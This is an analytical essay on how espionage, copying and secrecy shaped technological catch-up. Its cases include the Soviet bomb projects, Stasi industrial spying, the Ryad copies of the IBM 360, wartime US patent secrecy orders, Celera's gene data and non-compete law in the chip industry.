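Uranium was so scarce at first that one find may have sped up the Soviet bomb as much as espionage did. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reportedly said that it saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues give the same figure for the effect of all the intelligence on the bomb. Kurchatov's remark comes third-hand, however, and a year saved on the experimental reactor doesn't necessarily mean a year saved on the bomb, because he had begun planning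 the larger reactor before the experimental one ran. From 1946 most of the uranium came from Eastern Europe, mainly from large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

The United States took two years and seven months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took two years and eight months. The Americans had to invent the bomb during that time, whereas Khariton's team had a description of it before the Soviet reactor started. This suggests that in both countries the industrial work took longer than the design. But the Soviet Union had a smaller industrial base and had just lost much of it in the war, so stolen knowledge may also have made up for weaker factories.

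The spies could have speeded up the factories by helping Kurchatov choose among methods. He preferred graphite reactors to heavy-water ones because he expected graphite reactors to produce plutonium on an industrial scale a year earlier. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit this choice to Soviet experiments and an analysis of what Soviet industry could make. Knowing that graphite had worked in America must also have helped, but the American government had made that public in 1945 in the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. Soviet scientists used the report when they chose their methods.

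The best argument that espionage saved the Soviets time concerns spontaneous fission, which makes a gun design unworkable with reactor-made plutonium. Without spies, they would probably have discovered this only after a reactor had produced some plutonium, because the traces that a cyclotron makes undergo much less spontaneous fission. They obtained their first micrograms in December 1947 and had no larger supply until the following winter, so they might have had a gun design ready in 1948 and started on implosion only then. Los Alamos faced the same setback in the summer of 1944 and tested an implosion bomb a year later. At that speed, Soviet designers would have finished between early 1949 and early 1950, and they could easily have been slower. Fuchs and Hall let them work on implosion while others were still building the reactors.

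If implosion had proved too difficult, the Soviet Union could have built a gun-type bomb instead once it had enriched uranium in 1951. Holloway thinks it would have built a gun-type bomb first if the uranium had been available earlier. This limits the likely delay without espionage to about two years, unless enriching uranium would also have taken longer without Fuchs's information on gaseous diffusion.

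Copying a proven design also gave Kurchatov a much better chance of succeeding with the first bomb's worth of plutonium. The reactor had needed about a year to produce that plutonium. A failed test would have destroyed it, and the designers would have had to find the fault and wait for more.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviets also had stolen information for their next weapon, the hydrogen bomb, but it described a design that did not work. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. In 1948 Fuchs passed on ideas from a 1946 conference that the physicist Edward Teller had organised at Los Alamos. Soviet leaders had two groups study whether such a bomb was possible. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not.

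Tamm's group checked the calculations for the Zeldovich group's design and found that it would fail. Sakharov then proposed a bomb with alternating layers of nuclear material and fusion fuel, and Holloway has found no sign that Sakharov drew on intelligence. The Soviet Union tested this bomb in August 1953, with the force of about 400,000 tonnes of conventional explosive. It was a usable weapon, but its design limited how powerful it could be. The Americans had already tested a different design, about 25 times as powerful, in November 1952.

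Soviet scientists reached an equivalent of the American design by 1955 and tested it that November. In Holloway's account, the debris that Soviet aircraft collected from the American tests of 1954 showed only that the Americans had used fusion, though some writers have suspected that fallout revealed the design. He cites a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others sent to the Soviet leadership just before their own test, saying that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea but thought so, judging by the size of the American explosions. They would not have had to guess if they had learned the design from the debris. In 1947 a Soviet agent asked Fuchs about "the tritium bomb" in terms that made Fuchs suspect another source, so there may have been other leaks, but Holloway found no evidence of any later ones.

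Soviet leaders again reacted more strongly to public news than to their own experts. In the summer of 1949 their physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria, who was busy with the first atomic test, did nothing. Beria asked for draft orders as soon as President Truman announced the American programme early in 1950, and Stalin signed them within the month.

The Soviet Union trailed the United States by about four years on the atomic bomb, which it copied, and three years on the powerful hydrogen bomb, which it apparently designed itself. The hydrogen bomb project started from a much stronger position. By 1950 the Soviet Union had uranium mines, working reactors and a team that had already built a bomb, which seem to have helped it at least as much as a stolen design.

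## East German industrial espionage and the limits of copying

The best statistical evidence on the value of stolen technology comes from East Germany, whose spies collected it in the West for decades. Their work made East German industry about 15% more productive, relative to West Germany's, than it would otherwise have been. But West German industry was still several times as productive when the Berlin Wall fell, and the spying was associated with less research in East Germany. The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers were also useful but stayed seven years or more behind the originals.

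### What the spies sent home

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist countries, and East Germany came to rely on espionage to keep up. Its secret police, the Stasi, had a department for science and technology with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Most of the Stasi's informants in the West were salaried employees, many of them engineers in middle-ranking jobs. Stasi evaluators recorded the date, source and keywords of each item they received in a database called SIRA, then passed the material on to state companies and research institutes.

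The database survived the end of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate how much the stolen information helped East German industry. The database lists 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while the 20 most productive sent more than a fifth of the total. The top source, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344 items in eight years.

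Companies could order the technology they needed. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company that was also developing chips, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. An informant delivered information on manufacturing such circuits in May 1988, 18 months after the order, and a memory chip in June. Another informant supplied the technology for the one-megabit chip in September.

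Glitz and Meyersson linked the items to industries by assigning each of the 2,000 most common keywords, where possible, to one or more of 16 industries. An item with the keywords "microelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted towards both electronics and chemicals. They could place 151,627 items, about two thirds of which concerned electronics, computers and office machines. They left out items on subjects outside the 16 industries, such as military medicine.

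### From stolen documents to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output beyond what the measured amounts of labour and capital explain. For each industry they calculated the gap g, the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. They then tested whether the gap narrowed after the spies had sent more. In simplified form, their equation is

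change in g over the next three years = β × (items ÷ output) + γ × (patent gap) + δ × g + industry effect + year effect

The equation counts items from the previous three years, per million euros of the industry's output. The patent gap is the difference in patent applications between the two countries, which stands in for ordinary research because no consistent figures on research spending exist. The industry effect makes the estimate compare each industry with itself at other times, and the year effect removes anything that affected all industries at once. The equation includes the current gap g because an industry that has fallen unusually far behind tends to catch up somewhat even without espionage.

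Glitz and Meyersson estimated β at −0.052. At that estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in the inflow, about 1.4 items per million euros, narrowed the gap by about 7% within three years.

This estimate could be misleading if the spies concentrated on industries that the planners were already supplying with money and engineers, since those industries would have improved without stolen documents. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate with two instruments, which are variables that affect the inflow of information but should have no other connection with an industry's progress.

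The first instrument uses only informants who were already active in 1970. Glitz and Meyersson used the industries these informants reported on that year, and the total amount of information they sent later, to predict how much each industry would receive. The planners' decisions after 1970 have little influence on this prediction. The second instrument uses productive informants who stopped reporting, which reduced the supply of information to their industries. Nobody knows why they stopped, and if the Stasi tended to drop sources in industries that the planners had given up on, this estimate would also be biased.

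Both instruments give larger effects than the simple comparison, roughly 10% and 17% instead of 7%. These estimates are also much less certain, because there are only 16 industries. In a test suited to such a small sample, chance alone would produce a link as strong as the one in the simple comparison about 1% of the time, and links as strong as those from the instruments about 15% of the time.

Other checks support the result to varying degrees:

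- Overlapping periods. The main estimate uses three-year periods that overlap, so it counts the same years more than once. Periods that do not overlap give almost the same effect, with a 5% probability of arising by chance.
- Other countries. In a working version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) found that East German espionage had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies. This makes it less likely that the spies merely picked industries in which West Germany was about to slow down.
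- Electronics. Without electronics and computers, the estimated effect falls by about a fifth over one-year periods and by three quarters over five-year periods. Neither remaining effect is clearly different from zero, although the effects with electronics included are uncertain over these periods too.
- The measure of espionage. The link remains when Glitz and Meyersson divide the items by the industry's output in 1970 instead of its current output. It largely disappears when they divide by the number of workers or simply count the items.

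The last check is the most worrying, because there is no strong reason why a document should be worth more per euro of output than per worker. Espionage probably raised East German productivity, but the published figure makes the size of the effect look much more certain than it is.

### A large gain and a larger gap

Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (ITIF, 2020), an American think tank's summary of a late draft of the study, gives West German productivity as 3.6 times East Germany's. On that basis, East German productivity was 28% of the West German level and would have been 24% without espionage.

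The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same gain as about 15%, measured from the lower starting point. The association, whose journal published the study, reports a return of roughly 10 billion euros a year. A 15% gain over two decades is about 0.7% of extra growth a year. That is a lot for a programme with a few hundred staff at headquarters, but closing the remaining gap at that rate would have taken well over a century.

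The journal's figure replaces smaller ones from earlier drafts. The 2017 version put the gap at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, which would have lowered the East-to-West ratio by only about 2%. The estimated effect of extra information hardly changed between the 2017 and journal versions, so the total seems to depend heavily on how one measures productivity and adds up the industries.

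The benefits of theft also seem to have faded quickly. In the published estimates, when an industry's gap was unusually wide or narrow, it moved more than halfway back to its usual size within three years. If gains from stolen information faded at the same rate as other gains, a single batch of documents would have lost over half its effect in that time, and the spies would have had to keep delivering new material to preserve earlier gains.

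A large supply of information did little to help East Germany's electronics industry catch up with West Germany's. The industry received more than ten times as many items of information per million euros of output as machine building did. Yet over the 1970s and 1980s, the average West German worker in electronics and computers produced about seven times as much as the average East German one. Output per worker grew by about 12% every three years in both countries, so East Germany roughly kept pace. But it needed more capital to keep pace, and its total factor productivity (TFP) grew more slowly than West Germany's.

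Two further results help explain this. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain, so the number of documents a spy agency steals is a poor guide to the damage. Industries already closer to the West German level benefited most, which is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity. Yet the Stasi sent most of its material to electronics, which had one of the wider gaps.

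It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of a working version of the paper, gives three reasons for caution: East Germany had a planned economy, a trade embargo kept it from buying much of what it stole, and spying technology has since changed. The embargo probably made espionage look more valuable than it would be for a country that can buy the same products, hire foreign engineers and read the manuals.

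### Less research at home

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. According to the 2017 version, espionage crowded out ordinary research because companies could get results from the Stasi instead. The published study keeps this finding. Its online appendix shows that an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output led to about 0.2 fewer patent applications per million euros. The average was 1.7 in electronics and 0.9 in chemicals. With the informants of 1970 as the instrument, the effect is larger and very unlikely to be due to chance, so it is better supported than the effect on productivity.

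But patents are an imperfect measure of research. A factory that copies a West German process has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to make the process run. Some of the decline in patents may reflect a change in what engineers worked on. If they did less original research, the main estimate leaves out part of the harm from espionage, because it compares industries that patented the same amount.

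The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's scientific espionage from its files, considers it a failure. In her view, the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs, and East Germany put more and more resources into stealing technology instead of developing it. By her account, as reported by OODA Loop, advanced memory chips in the 1980s required far more spies and smuggled equipment than earlier technologies had. Glitz and Meyersson consider the programme a success, but Meyersson says it's "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

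The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Macrakis focuses on advanced computing while the economists average over all of industry across 20 years. Stolen information could improve a chemical plant or a textile mill for a long time. But the West replaced each generation of chips within a few years, and a country that had neglected its own research had to steal the next one too.

### Copying the IBM 360

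East Germany also took part in a Soviet-led effort to copy American computers. Soviet machines in the 1960s had unreliable components and too little memory, and users modified them so freely that even two computers of the same model were often incompatible, according to an intelligence report at the National Security Archive. To save time and money, Soviet planners decided to base a family of computers on the IBM 360, a highly successful series from the mid-1960s. In 1969 the Soviet Union and five East European countries agreed to build the family together, and they called it Ryad.

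The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that the first Ryad machines copied the IBM 360's data format and instruction set (the basic commands a computer can carry out). This was intended to let them use the large stock of existing IBM software. None of the machines exactly duplicated an IBM model. Their designers learned more from IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, than from studying IBM machines.

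The chips were harder to copy than the overall design. One Soviet series had the same pin connections as a popular American series from Texas Instruments, and the first circuit diagrams were identical. Production problems then forced the Soviet designers to change the circuits. American manufacturers kept such circuits fast by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet factories probably could not do this, so the designers added a transistor to reach the speed of the basic American chip. Texas Instruments also used an extra transistor, but in a version that ran almost twice as fast. The CIA judged that the Soviet processes for making these chips were five to seven years behind American ones.

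Software caused just as much trouble, even though it costs almost nothing to duplicate. Western experts thought the Soviet bloc took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences in hardware caused many faults. Young programmers disliked the tedious work of adapting someone else's code, and few had experience assembling and testing large systems. IBM's microcode, the lowest level of software, was practically useless because it controlled circuits the Soviet machines did not have.

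The East German model, the ES-1040, was an exception. It followed the IBM design closely enough to run an unmodified IBM operating system without problems. This is perhaps the nearest historical parallel to the theft of an AI model's weights, since users could run a finished digital product without understanding how it worked. But running the software required hardware that matched the original, and East Germany had the best engineers in the project.

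Published information could also mislead the copyists. The Soviet ES-1050 used circuit boards with 12 layers, when American designers typically used no more than four for similar components. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but hadn't realised that American developers had since lost enthusiasm because so many of the boards were defective. Some ES-1050s reportedly stood idle or barely worked for long periods. A visit to an American factory might have prevented the mistake, much as visits to a working laboratory helped the physicists copying Collins's laser.

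### Why the copies stayed behind

Copying can't start until the original exists, so a copy lags by at least the time it takes to make. IBM produced the first 360 models in 1964–65, and the first Ryad machines went into production seven or eight years later, in 1972. IBM's next series, the 370, appeared in 1970–71, and the Soviet Union was shipping its equivalents about nine years later, in late 1979. The second copy was no faster than the first, even though the engineers had much more experience by then.

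The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* described the Ryad project to copy IBM computers as at least three years behind schedule. The project's official history dates the decision to copy IBM to December 1969. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision almost exactly ten years before his article, around 1964. If Holland was right, even the first copies took about eight years from decision to production.

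Copying also committed the Soviet bloc to more copying, because once its users had IBM-style programs and training, each new generation of computers had to remain compatible with IBM's designs. The bloc would also have to use its machines for about seven years to recover what it had spent on them. The CIA put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of around 15 years. This was a forecast by a rival's intelligence agency, so it is weaker evidence than the production dates.

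The planners still had reasonable arguments for copying. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum defends the choice by citing Soviet research in which IBM 360 programs needed a third to two thirds as much memory as similar programs on Soviet machines. The CIA agreed that following IBM had removed many risks and in some cases saved staff and time. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, described the machines as backward by Western standards but considerably important to the economy.

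Original designs probably would not have reduced the lag either, because they would have had to use the same chips. The Soviet bloc's chip manufacturing was five to seven years behind, close to the lag of the finished computers. The bloc adopted ideas faster than that. One Ryad model used a new way of connecting the parts of its processor only a couple of years after Western manufacturers had used it in similar machines. As with the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, the slowest step in production limited how much time better information could save.

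### Weapons that are too complex to copy

If complex products are harder to copy, espionage should become less useful as technology advances. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the growing complexity of weapons has more than cancelled out the advantage latecomers get from using the leader's research without paying for it. Many scholars of international relations assume that latecomers do have an advantage, and some expect globalisation and cyber espionage to increase it.

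A hypothetical example shows why complex machines are harder to copy. Suppose a copyist can make each part of a machine work 99.9% of the time, and the machine fails if any part fails. A machine with ten parts then works 99% of the time, but one with 1,000 parts works only 37% of the time. Having plans for all 1,000 parts would not be enough, because the copyist also needs the skill to make each part almost perfectly and get the parts to work together.

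Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made older battleships obsolete, and challenged British superiority at sea. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, although it had apparently obtained a good deal of American technology. Engines were one of the main obstacles. In a follow-up article in The Diplomat, *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they noted that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They wrote that China lagged in engines and aerospace software, and that it had also had engine trouble with the J-15, a previous-generation fighter.

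One objection is that legal barriers may explain part of China's difficulty. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a response to the article, points to export controls and intellectual property law, which limit a follower's access to the industrial equipment it needs, and to the international arms trade, which also affects how military technology spreads. If these barriers matter a great deal, China's lag in 2019 is partly evidence that export controls work, and weaker evidence that complexity makes copying hard.

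Imperial Germany was also already one of the world's leading industrial powers when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China had to build much of its aerospace industry as it went along. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot separate the effect of the product's complexity from the effect of the copier's experience. The Ryad project offers some independent support for Gilli and Gilli, since the Soviet bloc copied the 360's basic design much more easily than its operating systems.

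Gilli and Gilli conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money. That is hard to reconcile with the East German results if it applies to technology in general, but it is more plausible for advanced weapons. A fighter jet slightly worse than its opponent may lose most of its battles, so a partial copy can be worth very little. An East German factory that used a stolen process badly could still produce more than before, and it had no Western competitors at home.

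## Patent secrecy orders and other cases where knowledge was closed off

Secrecy can hold back a country's own researchers as well as its rivals, and three episodes suggest by how much. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office kept more than 11,000 inventions secret, then released nearly all of them at once. In 1914, war cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. Around 2001, a company restricted the use of its data on human genes. In each case, research that depended directly on the closed knowledge seems to have fallen by between 15 and 40%, although the loss to a whole field was probably much smaller.

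### The wartime orders

Inventors normally get a temporary monopoly in return for letting the patent office publish their inventions. In July 1940, weeks after Gregory Breit began asking journals to hold back papers on fission, Congress let the Patent Office withhold patents and order secrecy for inventions whose disclosure might harm national defence. Inventors had no right to appeal these orders, and from 1941 the penalties included up to two years in prison. They could offer their work to the government, but could claim compensation only if they eventually got a patent.

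In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reconstructed the programme from the archives of the agencies involved. Patent examiners forwarded defence-related applications to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed them. Any one agency could have an order issued, but all four had to agree to lift it. The orders covered about one in 25 applications overall and, in the peak years, more than half of those in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

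The Patent Office cancelled almost all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Gross leaves out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret much longer.

### Comparing long secrecy with short

Secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations from other patents as typical patents of the same type and year. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so the extra citations don't mean that secrecy helped. Gross therefore compares inventions that stayed secret for a long time with those that stayed secret only briefly.

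The mass release makes this comparison much more convincing, because how long an invention stayed secret depended mainly on when the inventor had filed the application. An application from late 1940 typically stayed secret for about five years, and one from the spring of 1945 for a few months. If officials had lifted each order when the invention lost its military value, the inventions kept secret longest would have been unusual ones.

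Early and late inventions could still differ for other reasons, such as the course of the war. To allow for this, Gross also uses about 13,000 patents that officials reviewed for secrecy but left open. In simplified form, he calculates

effect of longer secrecy = (secret − reviewed but open, filed in 1940) − (secret − reviewed but open, filed in 1945)

where each term is the share of patents that at least one later patent cited by 1979, compared within the same type of technology. On average, 86% of patents received a citation. Among applicants without a contract from the government's wartime research agency, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than the reviewed ones, and those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The effect of longer secrecy is thus about −13 points, or 15% of the average. The number of citations shows a larger effect, since secret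 patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many as those from 1940. Put the other way round, longer secrecy cost an invention almost 40% of its citations.

Gross found no such effect for the agency's contractors. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with trustworthy people who needed it for development or manufacturing, so their work could still spread within a closed group. This suggests secrecy does much less harm when the people most likely to use the knowledge are allowed to see it. Szilard and his colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for papers on fission.

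But for all patents, the difference between 1940 and 1945 is only 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), gives the 15% figure for secret patents in general and adds only that the effect was weaker for contractors. There was a good reason to look at contractors separately, but a result that appears in only one part of the data deserves less confidence.

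The comparison could also mislead if officials changed their standards during the war. They ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945. If they had become less selective, the patents made secret late in the war would be less important on average, and Gross's estimate would be too low. If examiners had begun to forward only the stronger cases, the estimate would be too high. Gross checks this with firms' citations of their own patents. A firm knows its own secret inventions, so a change in standards should affect these citations but secrecy should not. He finds no effect on these citations.

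The loss seems to have been temporary. Inventions kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. In a summary of his study, Gross writes that the policy may have wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention. That is a strong description of a gap this size, and he found no detectable effect on whether an invention became highly cited.

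### Firms and products

Firms that received many secrecy orders tended to leave the technologies those orders covered. Gross calculated what share of each firm's wartime applications in a technology became secret, then checked whether the firm patented anything in that technology after the war. Relative to its record in the early 1930s, a firm whose applications were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in the technology in 1946–50 than a firm with almost no secret applications. The gap was 30 points in the early 1950s and 25 in the late 1950s. Firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war account for most of the effect, with a gap of 67 points in 1946–50. For larger firms and for the research agency's contractors, the effect is not clearly different from zero.

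Gross's measure of secrecy may account for part of the effect on small firms. His sample includes only firms with at least one secrecy order, so a firm that filed a single application during the war has a secrecy rate of 100%, while a firm that filed 50 almost never does. Some firms may therefore have high rates because they were already giving up on a technology and filing few applications. Small firms with high rates had apparently begun to patent less in the late 1930s, before any orders existed, although that estimate is very uncertain.

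The firms may also have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research instead. Earlier work suggests that large firms are the most likely to switch from patents to trade secrets, but here small firms reacted most. Less research would also explain why the effect outlasted the war, since a firm that has moved its staff and equipment out of a field cannot easily return. The effect may also have lasted because Congress made secrecy orders permanent policy in 1951, so the risk of receiving one never went away.

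The evidence on products comes from a single company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. Gross searched five of its catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. Secrecy apparently kept some products off the market for a few years, though other companies may have sold substitutes.

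### Whether the secrets stayed secret

Gross tested whether the orders worked by tracking about 1,100 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Before 1945, words from secret patents became no more common in books or in the text of other patents than words from open patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years.

This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, but the secrecy orders were only one of the reasons. The armed forces also classified their own work, and they had begun to talk about radar by the end of the war. We also can't tell from published books what foreign governments knew. Soviet intelligence, for example, had a description of the plutonium bomb before the American public had heard of it. The orders probably stopped rivals from learning about inventions by reading patents, which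 is the easiest way to learn about them, but we can't tell from Gross's data how much this slowed Germany or Japan.

### Scientists cut off in 1914

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists kept their German colleagues out of most international conferences, a boycott that officially ended only in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used date stamps from Harvard's library to measure delays in journal deliveries. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

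Scientists soon lost track of the enemy's research. The share of their references that went to recent enemy work fell by about 85%, relative to references to work from home. They went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as much as before, so ignorance of the newer work is a more likely explanation than resentment.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on the enemy camp's best research with those who had depended on research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the enemy camp, mostly German, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

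A field that relied on German papers may also have relied on German chemicals and instruments, which were hard to get during the war. But the result holds when Iaria and colleagues compare only scientists in the same field and the same camp, who would have faced many of the same shortages. It also holds without chemists, many of whom worked on weapons.

Access to the very best work mattered most. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The drop in papers was also 5 to 15 times as large for the more productive half of scientists as for the less productive half, as one would expect if the more productive scientists were better able to absorb and use new research.

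The episode differs from ordinary secrecy because nobody was hiding a particular discovery. Scientists lost conferences and personal contact as well as journals, so the 30% includes the effect of losing tacit knowledge that a patent would not have contained.

### Celera's genes

In the third case, anyone could look at the data but not everyone could use it freely. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence human DNA faster than the public Human Genome Project. Its 2001 draft contained 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Celera let academic researchers use the data without charge, but they could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

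*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) found that Celera's genes attracted less research than other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009 they had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. Part of this gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance. After adjusting for earlier research on each gene, Williams estimates the reduction in research and products at roughly 20 to 30%.

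Her most convincing test compares Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year of its release. The second group soon had as many publications per year as the first. But years later, scientists were still less likely to have linked a gene in the second group to a disease or other trait. This pattern is consistent with the field losing a year of research to the extra year of restrictions and never making it up.

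These mild restrictions had a surprisingly large effect, given that academic research was formally exempt. Companies may have feared revealing their ideas to Celera, which was developing its own products. Academics were sometimes unsure what the contract allowed. One told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

### What a whole field loses

All these estimates compare research that depended on closed knowledge with similar research that did not. The lower end of the range, 15%, is Gross's figure for whether an invention was cited at all, and the upper end, almost 40%, is his figure for the number of citations. The estimates from the other two studies fall in between, so a loss of 20 to 30% is a reasonable central estimate for researchers who had no other good access to the knowledge. However, the three studies measure different things, so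 their agreement may be partly a coincidence.

The loss to a whole field depends on how much of its knowledge is closed. If every secrecy order reduced follow-on work by 15 to 40%, then with one in 25 inventions secret, follow-on work across all technologies would fall by around 1 or 2%. In radar, where about 60% of applications were secret in the worst year, it would fall by roughly 10 to 25%. These figures are probably too high, because the government's contractors lost little and other researchers could turn to open subjects. Some of the scientists who avoided Celera's genes presumably worked on other genes instead. Gross notes that the technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, but he had no good way to tell how fast they would have grown without the orders.

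Patents and citations also leave out inventions that firms never tried to patent. In the 1940s, patent examiners chose most of the citations, so a citation from that time shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the second inventor had learned from the first. American patents began to list citations only in 1947, so much of the early work that built on open wartime patents is missing, which probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it was. Williams avoided some of these problems by counting publications and diagnostic tests directly.

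None of the estimates include research that firms do only because they expect to keep the results to themselves. Wartime secrecy orders are a poor test of this incentive because they could stop a firm from selling its own invention. When secrecy is voluntary, as when AI companies publish less, a firm can still profit from what it hides. Voluntary secrecy may therefore discourage the firm's own research less than a secrecy order would, while outsiders lose just as much.

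After Celera announced its plans, the public genome project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. If they were right, competition from a company that hoped to sell restricted data brought the whole genome forward by up to two years. Celera's contracts covered only about 6% of the genes, for no more than two years, so the field may well have gained more from Celera's entry than it lost from the restrictions. Williams suggests a single payment to Celera in exchange for open data might have achieved the same speed without the restrictions.

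## Engineers who changed employers: non-compete law and the chip industry

Just as Celera used contracts to control what others did with its data, employers use non-compete agreements to control where their engineers can work next, which limits what rivals can learn by hiring them. Some American states enforce these agreements and others refuse to, and several states have changed their rules, so economists can measure what happens when engineers are less free to move. When states enforce the agreements, inventors change employers less often, by roughly 8 to 20% in the best-known case. States that tightened their rules also produced fewer patents, even though companies there may have spent more on research. The finding that patenting falls is fairly well supported, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

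### What a non-compete forbids

In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to join or start a competing firm for some time after leaving. *Non-compete Agreements*, a research review by Marx and Fleming, cites a survey of 1,029 engineers. Nearly half said an employer had asked them to sign a non-compete, and the usual term was one or two years. Barely three in ten of those asked had heard about it in the job offer, so most had already turned down other jobs by the time they saw it.

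Employees generally also promise not to disclose their employer's secrets, but a firm can rarely tell whether a former engineer is using its methods at a rival's laboratory. It can easily find out that the engineer works there, so a non-compete is much easier to enforce. But a non-compete also covers far more than secrets. One speech recognition specialist with a doctorate and 20 years in the field guessed that her employer had added about 2% to what she knew. When she left, her non-compete kept her out of the whole field, and she ended up doing data entry.

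Non-competes mostly work without a lawsuit. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs had left the industry. No former employer had sued any of them, but they left because they expected trouble if they stayed.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In 1965, technology companies around Route 128, a highway outside Boston, employed about three times as many people as those in Silicon Valley. Ten years later, Silicon Valley's companies employed about 15% more than Route 128's. Silicon Valley's chip industry overtook Boston's earlier. In 1959, the Boston area had 27,500 workers making semiconductors and other electronic components, and Silicon Valley had 10,000. By 1970 Silicon Valley led by 28,500 to 19,500, and by 1980 it had 64,000 workers while Boston still had about 19,000.

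AnnaLee Saxenian, who compared the two regions in *Regional Advantage* (1994), thought the main reason was how their companies worked. Boston's engineers tended to stay with one large firm that did most things itself. Silicon Valley's engineers moved between companies, founded new ones and did business with their former colleagues. In the 1970s, electronics firms there lost more than 35% of their employees in an average year. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited "the mobility of our personnel, which quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques" throughout the industry.

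Saxenian attributed the difference to California's more relaxed culture. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the culture grew out of the law. Massachusetts enforces non-competes, while California has refused to since the 1870s, when it assembled its legal code from Spanish, Mexican and English law without technology companies in mind.

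Gilson argues that tacit knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs, and that it matters most while a product is new. Once production becomes routine, companies can move it to wherever land and labour are cheap, as Silicon Valley's chip makers did with their simpler chips. A region therefore stays ahead only if its companies keep inventing new products, and engineers who carry know-how from one company to the next help them do this. But no company wants to be the first to give up its non-competes, because it would lose engineers to rivals and be unable to hire theirs. California's ban removed this problem by applying to every company at once.

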